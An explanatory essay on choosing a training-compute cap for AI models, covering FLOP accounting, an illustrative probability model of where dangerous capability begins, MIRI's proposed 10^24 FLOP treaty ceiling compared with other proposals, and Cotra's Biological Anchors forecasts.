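# Choosing a Training-Compute Cap When the Danger Point Is Unknown

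## What a training-compute cap is, and the two ways to set it wrong

A training-compute cap is a rule against training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Its advocates want to prevent models capable of catastrophe, and they limit computation because AI models have generally become more capable as developers used more of it in training. But nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and the amount falls as methods improve. A cap can therefore be too high, allowing developers to train a dangerous model, or too low, banning useful models that would have hurt no one.

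A cap is stricter than the compute thresholds legislators have written so far. A developer who crosses one of those thresholds, such as the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act, must notify the authorities and test the model, but may still train it.

### Counting the arithmetic

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in word fragments called tokens and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. This arithmetic is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centers, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations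 if it runs at full speed for a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

With numbers this large, people compare by orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. 10^26 is two orders of magnitude above 10^24, so a hundred times as much. For most language models a short formula gets close enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Jared Kaplan and colleagues used this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out some smaller terms that matter little in large models. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so the convention is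 to count only those active parameters.

For example, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10^11 times 1.56 × 10^13 is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A single A100 would need nearly four thousand years to do that much computation.

A second method, set out in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), calculates compute from the hardware. Developers multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips at about 400 trillion operations a second each, roughly 41% of their peak. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 67 days. An inspector who saw such a cluster busy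 for ten weeks could infer a run of this size without seeing the model.

Which computation to count is less settled. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the first and largest stage, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% in the models they knew. The European Commission counts nearly everything that feeds into the finished model, including computation used to generate private synthetic data that the developer then discards. It accepts an error of 30% in either direction, which is small when compute is compared in factors of ten. A developer who trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, need not count the larger model's training. This exclusion would matter more under a cap than under a trigger, because two runs that each stay under the cap could feed one model whose total training compute exceeds it.

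The table gives a model near each level from 10^22 to 10^27. The figures for GPT-3 and PaLM come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and the one for Qwen3-8B comes from *UberWeb* (2026). The rest are from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute when developers keep it secret. When Epoch AI has to estimate compute from a model's test scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

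| Level (FLOP) | A model near it | Its training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | GPT-3, a small version (6.7 billion parameters) | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 10^23 | GPT-3, full size | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 | Qwen3-8B; PaLM | 1.7 × 10^24; 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | GPT-4; Llama 3.1 405B | 2.1 × 10^25 (rough); 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | Claude Opus 4; Grok 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative); about 5 × 10^26 |
| 10^27 | No publicly known model | |

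Grok 4's training run is the largest that Epoch AI knows of. GPT-4's size is no longer remarkable. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could fit more than twenty such runs into a month. The scale ranks runs by size, not ability, and most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models stayed under 10^26 FLOP.

### Why limit compute and not capability

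Developers plan a model's training compute in advance but find out what it can do mostly by training and testing it, which makes capability harder to limit beforehand, even though it is what people fear. Meta, for example, had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP before it settled the size of Llama. To find the size that would make the best use of that budget, it trained a series of small models, the largest with 10^22 FLOP. Extrapolating from these gave 402 billion parameters, and Meta built a model with 405 billion.

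Capability can sometimes be predicted. Meta also used those small runs and some older models to forecast Llama's score on ARC Challenge, a test of reasoning, and the forecast was only slightly low. This worked because smaller models already had scores on the test, which gave Meta a curve to extend. There may be no such curve for an ability that no smaller model shows. Heim and Koessler note that abilities can jump, or seem to, while a model's underlying error rate improves smoothly.

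Outsiders can also check compute more easily. A company that rents out chips can see how much a customer used without learning the model's design or its training data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) builds on this with a scheme in which a developer shows that a forbidden run did not happen, partly by proving which other runs did. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regulatory regime has an independent technical way to confirm the compute that developers report. With the same methods, a smaller run yields a weaker model, whereas a developer who wanted to stay under a limit on test scores might do so without giving up much real ability.

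Limits could also be based on measures other than training compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

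Heim and Koessler supply much of the case for using compute as a measure, but they would not base a cap on it. Compute is only loosely related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it as a first filter and base any restrictions on tests of the finished model. In their view, a crude measure should trigger light requirements, whereas a cap attaches the most burdensome requirement to the crudest measure.

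Supporters of a cap reply that tests of a finished model may come too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The model is a file of about a terabyte, which anyone with access can copy, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Much of the case for a cap therefore depends on whether governments can contain a dangerous model once it exists. If they can, training first and testing afterward is better and wastes less. If they cannot, the limit has to rest on something they can know before training, and compute is the most practical candidate.

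### The danger point

The danger point is the training compute at which, with the methods of a given date, a model first has the capability that the cap is meant to prevent. It depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett counts models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, models that could substantially help build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. Adding to this list can lower the danger point but cannot raise it. A government that also worries about automated AI research may therefore need a lower cap than one that worries only about direct attacks, even if the two agree on every technical fact.

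The date matters as much, because researchers keep finding better training methods and data, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Even at a threefold efficiency gain a year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, the danger point falls by a factor of ten in a little over two years. Improvements after pretraining have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler estimate that these are equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggest that regulators might leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements.

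One could keep the danger point fixed by measuring effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. That tracks risk better, but the gain is hard to measure, and the dispute over its size would carry over to any legal limit based on it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service with Heim among its authors, advises regulators to use compute to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day. It advises against trying to follow a fixed level of capability over time, which a cap has to attempt.

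### Two errors

The first mistake is to set the cap above the danger point, which makes it legal to train a dangerous model. It hardly matters whether the cap is too high by a factor of two or a thousand, because a developer only has to reach the danger point. Lowering the cap afterward does not help much if copies of the model are already circulating.

If the cap is set far below the danger point, society loses every safe model between the two levels, along with whatever science, medicine or convenience those models would have brought. This loss grows with the distance between the levels. The authority can correct the mistake by raising the cap, but it cannot recover the lost years. It may also be slow to notice the mistake, because nobody trains the forbidden models and so nobody learns that they were harmless. A screening trigger can also be set too low, but developers then face extra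 paperwork and testing rather than a ban on training the model.

The safety margin is the distance between the cap and the best estimate of the danger point, and it shrinks as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this improvement both as less compute for the same ability and as more ability for the same compute. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, a fixed cap comes closer each year to allowing one. The models it allows also keep getting better, so keeping the cap means giving up less.

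### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the base-10 logarithm of the danger point with today's methods is normally distributed with mean 27 and standard deviation 1.5. The best guess is then 10^27 FLOP, with about a two-thirds chance that the true value is between roughly 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^28. A logarithm suits this uncertainty because experts may disagree by large factors, with one thinking another's figure is a hundred times too high.

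The chance that danger begins below a cap of 10^c FLOP is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below (c − 27) / 1.5. For a cap of 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is −1.33, which gives a chance of about 9%.

| Cap (FLOP) | Chance that danger begins below it |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2% |
| 10^25 | 9% |
| 10^26 | 25% |
| 10^27 | 50% |

A cap set at the best guess for the danger point has a 50% chance of being too high. Lowering it by a factor of ten cuts that risk by 25 percentage points, the next factor of ten cuts it by 16, and the third by only 7, while each step bans models across another tenfold range of training compute. Any fixed cap also becomes riskier as training becomes more efficient. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a cap of 10^25 would carry the 25% risk that a cap of 10^26 carries today.

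The low end depends heavily on the assumed spread. Doubling the standard deviation to 3 raises the chance of danger below 10^24 from 2% to 16%, with the best guess unchanged. The curve also doesn't account for experience with existing models. Taken literally, it gives a 42% chance that the danger point lies below the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. Someone who thinks models of that size have proved safe would remove much of the probability at the low end. They would remove less if they considered that methods have improved since Grok 4 and that Barnett's definition includes models that are dangerous only after modification.

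Proposed caps differ by as much as a factor of 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. On the illustrative curve, the chance of permitting the dangerous model is 2% at the lowest of these caps and 50% at the highest.

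## A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP: the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lowest of these four bans, at 10^24 FLOP, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. Their draft treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

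### What the draft bans and what it allows

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, get approval, accept monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 | Banned |

A developer who wanted to train in the monitored band would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show them the code and data and could use only methods from an approved list. A new international technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

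Older models would stay legal, even those above the ceiling. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download, so Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people from using them. They think a treaty could stop large modifications, however, so the draft counts any new training of an older model as post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, and bans it above 10^23 FLOP. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. Unlike the draft, that treaty required the naval powers to scrap dozens of existing warships.

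The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, because a cap on compute alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues put gradual progress in these methods at threefold a year, and they also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. If the restrictions worked, the danger point would stay roughly where it was when the treaty took effect.

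The ceiling has stayed at 10^24 FLOP while other parts of the treaty have changed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but a council of 15 countries that decides mostly by majority vote. The November 2025 draft replaces this with a council of the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026 with the same thresholds. In both drafts, the numbers are best guesses that negotiators would have to revisit.

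### The reasons for 10^24

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice. MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, so it accepts that a ceiling can be too low as well as too high.

MIRI's main reason for a low ceiling is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce superintelligence, an automated AI researcher, or any other dangerous ability. Forecasts of pretraining loss do not answer this, because they assume fixed methods and data and do not show what real-world abilities a given loss would produce. MIRI calls its ceiling a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins. It is also gambling that runs below 10^22 FLOP, whose methods nobody would inspect, would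 remain harmless even if they used the results of secret, forbidden research.

MIRI also thinks the best models of 2025 may have been close to some dangerous abilities, though not yet dangerous in the sense that matters for the treaty. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. Anecdotal evidence also suggested that AI was speeding up AI research inside the companies. An AI that could do such research by itself would be a particular problem for the treaty, because restrictions on research would be harder to verify if many people had such an AI.

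MIRI argues for caution by comparing this uncertainty to driving in thick fog. A driver who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far off it is, should slam on the brakes. The comparison gives a persuasive reason to err toward a low cap, but it doesn't produce a number. Slamming on the brakes would mean banning all training, whereas MIRI would allow runs up to 10^24 FLOP because the models are worth having. Weighing that value against the danger requires knowing how likely a further increase in compute is to reach the danger point, and how bad that would be compared with the benefit of better models.

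MIRI sets the ceiling lower still because it expects one to two years to pass before the treaty takes effect. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, and MIRI believes recent progress has been much faster than that. Even at the threefold rate, the ceiling is less severe than it looks. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. After a two-year delay, a developer could legally train an equally capable model from scratch for roughly a million dollars.

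Enforcement is a reason for a higher ceiling, because inspectors would notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP far more easily than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24. MIRI gave this little weight, but it did check the ceiling against the smallest cluster that the treaty would monitor. Anyone could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside the monitored facilities. At full speed an H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second, so for 16 of them:

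10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find a cluster of 16 chips, so much of the protection comes from the two years that the cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed. No training run has lasted that long, and MIRI thinks that one might be detected. Chips run slower in practice, and at the 400 trillion operations a second per chip that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the run would take nearly five years. The same 16 chips could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week at full speed, which is enough computing that hobbyists would not cross the threshold by accident.

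MIRI also considered the goal of stopping AI from improving at all. Someone worried about job losses might want that, since even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI wants only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous models. It hopes these are some way beyond the best existing models but doesn't know how far, so it recommends staying below the frontier anyway.

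### A rule for how far to go

The fog argument is missing a comparison of losses. Let V be the loss from a catastrophe and b the benefit of raising the cap tenfold. Let c be the base-10 logarithm of the cap, F(c) the probability that the danger point lies below the cap, and f(c) the probability density at c.

Suppose an authority considers raising the cap by a small step, Δ. If the danger point already lies below c, the catastrophe happens with or without the step. The step matters only in the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − F(c), and there it brings a benefit of bΔ. The chance that the danger point lies inside the step is f(c)Δ, and then it costs V. So the step is worth taking as long as

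b × (1 − F(c)) > V × f(c)

which is the same as

f(c) / (1 − F(c)) < b / V

The left side is the hazard, which is the chance, per order of magnitude, that danger begins just above the cap, given that it does not begin below. The rule is to raise the cap until the hazard equals b/V. If the probability distribution for the danger point is a bell curve, the hazard always increases with the cap, so only one cap satisfies the rule.

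On the earlier illustrative curve, with a best guess of 10^27 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the hazard at a cap of 10^24 is about 0.037 per order of magnitude. Raising the cap by a tenth of an order of magnitude therefore adds a 0.37% chance of catastrophe. If V is 100 times b, the expected loss is 0.37b and the benefit is only 0.1b, so the cap is already too high. If V is 10 times b, the expected loss is 0.037b and the authority should raise the cap.

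| V/b | Best ceiling (FLOP) | Chance that danger begins below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 10^27 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 10^26 | 25% |
| 8 | 10^25 | 9% |
| 10 | 10^24.8 | 7% |
| 27 | 10^24 | 2% |
| 100 | 10^23.2 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^22.0 | 0.04% |

Readers can use the table to find the ceiling for a given ratio, or the ratio implied by a given ceiling. On this curve, someone who supports a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP acts as if a catastrophe were about 27 times as bad as losing an order of magnitude of compute, while someone who supports 10^27 acts as if it were almost twice as bad.

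The rule assumes that developers use all the compute they are allowed, that each order of magnitude is worth the same, and that the first dangerous model causes the catastrophe. If it might not, V shrinks roughly in proportion to the probability that it does. The benefit b also has to cover the whole time the cap is in force.

The width of the curve matters at least as much as V/b. Halving the standard deviation to 0.75 while keeping V/b at 100 raises the best ceiling from 10^23.2 to about 10^24.9, about as far as it would rise if V/b fell from 100 to 10. This reduction in uncertainty is worth about 2b, counting both the extra models and the lower risk. New evidence would probably also move the best guess, and the ceiling with it, but the average gain is the same.

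Research on where danger begins is usually worth more than settling a moderate dispute about the ratio. If the true V/b is 100, an authority that uses 300 loses about 0.2b, and one that uses 30 loses about 0.75b. The exception is a very low ratio. An authority that used 10 would lose more than 5b, because it would accept a 7% chance of catastrophe. An authority that is unsure of the ratio is therefore safer guessing high.

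### What the rule makes of MIRI's number

MIRI cannot have a V/b of 27 in mind. It thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, and hardly anyone would say that human extinction is only 27 times as bad as somewhat larger models are good. But with a V/b of a million, the illustrative curve gives a ceiling of about 10^19.5 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in nine hours. The curve was chosen for convenience, and this ceiling depends entirely on its far end, where nobody has any evidence.

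The rule gives a more sensible answer if MIRI is right about existing models and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is not dangerous. The hazard below that level is then zero for models trained with the same methods. Just above it, the hazard is still about 0.45 on the illustrative curve, because the hazard is by definition calculated on the assumption that danger does not begin lower down. For any V/b above about 2.2, whether 10 or a million, the rule therefore sets the cap exactly at the largest run known to be safe.

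That level is 500 times MIRI's ceiling, so something else has to explain the gap. If methods improve threefold a year, a two-year delay accounts for a factor of 9, leaving about 55. If they improve tenfold a year, the delay accounts for a factor of 100, leaving only 5. The remainder has to cover secret research, tests that miss dangerous abilities, and models that become dangerous only after someone modifies them. Grok 4 may also have used its compute less well than the best methods allow, which would make its apparent safety weaker evidence of what others could do with the same amount.

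This makes 10^24 easier to defend than the fog comparison does, but it also means the number could change. If governments could bring the treaty into force in months, or trusted the tests of existing models, they could raise the ceiling without caring any less about extinction. A longer delay or faster progress would call for a lower ceiling.

### Other proposed ceilings

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP before MIRI did, with regulation starting at 10^21. A review of such proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), gives Miotti's number as 10^21, which is the threshold for regulation rather than for the ban.

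The two proposals set the same ceiling but differ in scope and date. Miotti's treaty would also prohibit possessing or using systems above the ceiling, so as worded it would have taken GPT-4, which was trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, out of service. MIRI would let people keep such models. Between Miotti's proposal in 2023 and MIRI's in late 2025, threefold yearly progress would have cut the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold, so the same ceiling allowed considerably better models by the later date. Miotti expected this, and the treaty provides for a review at least once a year.

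In the companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), Miotti described 10^24 as around the size of ChatGPT. The paper argued for the cap because human-level AI seemed near. GPT-4 was doing well in professional exams, several experts expected human-level AI within a few years, and an old estimate of the brain's computing power suggested it would arrive in the 2020s. Since most AI development used far less compute, Miotti expected the ban to affect few people. The ban would exempt one multinational research consortium, which makes sense if the main danger is a race between companies, but less sense if, as MIRI believes, nobody knows how to build such a system safely.

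Two later proposals allow a thousand times more. *How to Catch a GPU* lists one under Miotti's name, with a ban above 10^27 FLOP and regulation from 10^25. It evidently comes from *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group Control AI. The other is an example in the *Appendixes* to the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, with a ban on training above 10^27 FLOP and registration from 10^25. The example also limits how fast anyone may run a model to 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. An international agency could lower the training limit as algorithms improved, or raise it given something like a proof of safety.

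| Proposal | Ban above | Rules begin at | V/b implied by the curve | Best guess for the danger point if V/b is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023 treaty) | 10^24 | 10^21 | 27 | 10^27.8 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 27 | 10^27.8 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 1.9 | 10^30.8 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 1.9 | 10^30.8 |

The last two columns show what someone would have to believe to choose each ceiling, first about losses and then about the danger point. The belief in the fourth column can't be the real reason for a ban at 10^27, because Aguirre writes of the likely end of civilization, and nobody who expects that would equate the loss with less than two orders of magnitude of compute. The belief in the fifth is more plausible. With V/b at 100 and the same spread, the cap belongs 3.8 orders of magnitude below the best guess, so a ban at 10^27 fits someone who expects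 danger at around 10^31. A narrower spread could also explain the ban, as could the belief that every existing model is safe, since 10^27 is just above the largest known run.

Aguirre (2025) also relies on other rules to deal with much of the danger. *Chapter 8* of the essay separates AI that governments must prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general AI that they must manage. Below the ban, a developer of highly capable, general and autonomous AI would need approval for a safety plan before training, and would face strict liability for harm unless the system qualified for an exemption. If those rules stopped nine in ten dangerous models, a ban at 10^27 would be consistent with a V/b at least ten times higher than the table shows. The ceilings are not fully comparable, because a high ceiling with strict rules below it could be safer than a low one that people evade.

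The proposals also count compute differently. In Aguirre's appendixes, a distilled model's total includes the training compute of the larger model it was distilled from. This avoids the gap in the European method and makes the 10^27 limit somewhat stricter than it looks.

### Objections that the ceiling is too low

The most obvious objection is the loss of useful AI, especially in medicine and science. Scher and colleagues admit in the conference version that their plan "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider the race to superintelligence worse. Their plan would allow the technical body to permit runs above 10^24 FLOP for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the limits on research would not affect narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and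 scientific discovery.

In the rule, a good exception lowers b because people lose less when the cap blocks a model, which supports a lower cap. How much it lowers b depends on whether the benefits come from specialized or general systems. A model trained only to read scans might get an exception, but a general model that was also good at biology would not, because MIRI is worried about generality.

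The length of the halt also weakens the case for a low ceiling. If V stays the same and the halt lasts ten times as long, b is up to ten times larger and the best ceiling rises by one to two orders of magnitude. Scher and colleagues reply that a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot but might also be too short to learn how to control superintelligence. That is a good argument for a long halt, but it doesn't show that the ceiling should stay at 10^24 throughout, and their draft allows for changes.

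A second group of objections concerns evasion. One commenter on MIRI's thresholds post thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, an amount one H100 can perform in little more than a day. No government could enforce a ban at that level, so the commenter wanted a plan that did not depend on enforcing one. If danger begins that low, any enforceable cap would offer limited protection, and the choice between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP would hardly matter.

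Hiding a training run of 10^24 FLOP would not be very hard, because a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s, running as efficiently as Meta's did, could reach that total in about a month. The draft therefore relies on finding the chips. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, and inspectors would look for the rest through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice visits. To stop developers from getting around the limit by joining many small clusters, the draft also counts chips as one cluster if they share a fast enough connection or work on the same job. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could make this work, but nobody has tried it.

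Another commenter pointed out that the ceiling is far below the levels at which existing laws apply, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California, and guessed that legislators had chosen those levels for political feasibility. One of MIRI's authors agreed and replied that the post had focused on safety. MIRI argues that policies often lack political will until opinion suddenly shifts, and that a crisis or a near miss could change minds quickly. It suggests working up to the treaty in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

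Slowing AI development has some public support. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, which josefely quotes in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly. But people who want slower progress may not want a decades-long ban on new models the size of DeepSeek-R1.

Some supporters of a slowdown would start with the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes domestic rules that delay AI above a specified level of capability. It argues that this would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about acting alone. They estimate that an American pause might give around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

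If the treaty came into force, it would also have to last. A low ceiling gives members more to gain by leaving, particularly if unused improvements in hardware and methods pile up. The draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal, but it lets countries keep their chips, so a country that openly broke the rules could start a large run quickly. Scher and colleagues considered having the chips and factories decommissioned, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive plan so that countries could keep running existing models.

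The procedure for changing the ceiling may be a greater weakness. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the threshold at once, but only for thirty days. After that, the change lapses if either the United States or China objects. Either country alone could therefore keep the cap at 10^24, even if new methods had brought the danger point below it.

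## Biological Anchors and later forecasts of the compute that dangerous AI needs

The rule for raising a cap needs a probability distribution for the danger point, and the bell curve around 10^27 FLOP was only an illustration. Researchers have built distributions from evidence, but to predict when advanced AI would arrive, not to set a limit. The best known is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. TAI, or transformative AI, means a model that, if many copies of it were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

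Cotra estimated the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained one, so she based her estimate on the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible and whose computation scientists can roughly estimate. But a brain has no training run, so the estimate depends heavily on what one counts as its training.

### Six hypotheses about the brain's training

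The simplest estimate counts the operations a human brain performs in one lifetime. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and peaks after 10^9 seconds (32 years), the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models learn much less from the same experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained for 10,000 lifetimes.

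At the other extreme, one can count all the computation animal brains have done since the first neurons. Cotra took a nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. A population of around 10^21 nematodes, each performing 10^4 operations a second, comes to 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

Cotra put most weight on three hypotheses in between, which start from the size of the brain. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's computation for each second of experience, and about 3 × 10^14 parameters, some 740 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The training compute is then

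operations per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This may be as little as a second for predicting the next word, and could be months or years for learning a new profession. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and a year.

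The last hypothesis bases the parameter count on the 750 million bytes of the human genome instead of on the brain, but keeps horizons of a year or more. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, but she thought the genome might indicate how much long-horizon training an ordinary network needs.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median, 2020 methods (FLOP) | Median, 2026 methods, if progress is threefold a year |
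|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 4 × 10^31 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^35 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 1.4 × 10^38 |
| More than any of these | 10% | | |

The lifetime median is 10^28 FLOP rather than 10^27 because Cotra reduced the probability of low answers. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train and cost about a million dollars. If a training run of that size could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done one for the profit. Cotra therefore set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher values.

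Cotra set the weights by judgment. She thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough, and a 90% chance for the evolution amount or less, and she divided the rest according to how plausible each hypothesis seemed. Since 35% of the weight is on hypotheses that require less compute than the medium-horizon one and 35% is on hypotheses that require more, the median is somewhere near 10^35 FLOP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

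### Converting the estimate to a later year

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the requirement in a later year is

requirement with 2020 methods ÷ g^(years since 2020)

Cotra assumed that the compute needed would halve every two to three years, so g was about 1.3 and six years of progress would cut the requirement by a factor of 5. She based this on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on improving image classification results but could not yet measure progress toward a transformative model.

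Methods improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, puts the improvement at threefold a year and explains that methods improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the 2012 test. Over six years, threefold annual improvement compounds to a factor of 729, about 150 times Cotra's figure. The retrospective puts total growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold implied by Cotra's assumptions. Most of the error came from underestimating progress in methods, since Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close.

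This error matters even more for setting a cap than for forecasting a date. A cap limits compute but not methods, so whoever sets it needs an accurate g and can largely ignore forecasts of spending and chip prices. Cotra had acknowledged spending the least time on estimating g.

As a result, the forecast dates were too late. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the model's probability of affordable transformative AI as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her software engineering forecasts from that January already seemed much too conservative.

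### The Direct Approach: from loss to imitation

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates compute needs without using the brain as a reference point. (Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch, is not the Barnett of MIRI.) Its method, the Direct Approach, uses an idea from the Turing test. If an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least roughly as good at science as they are. The method therefore estimates how much compute a model needs to imitate people for the length of a scientific paper.

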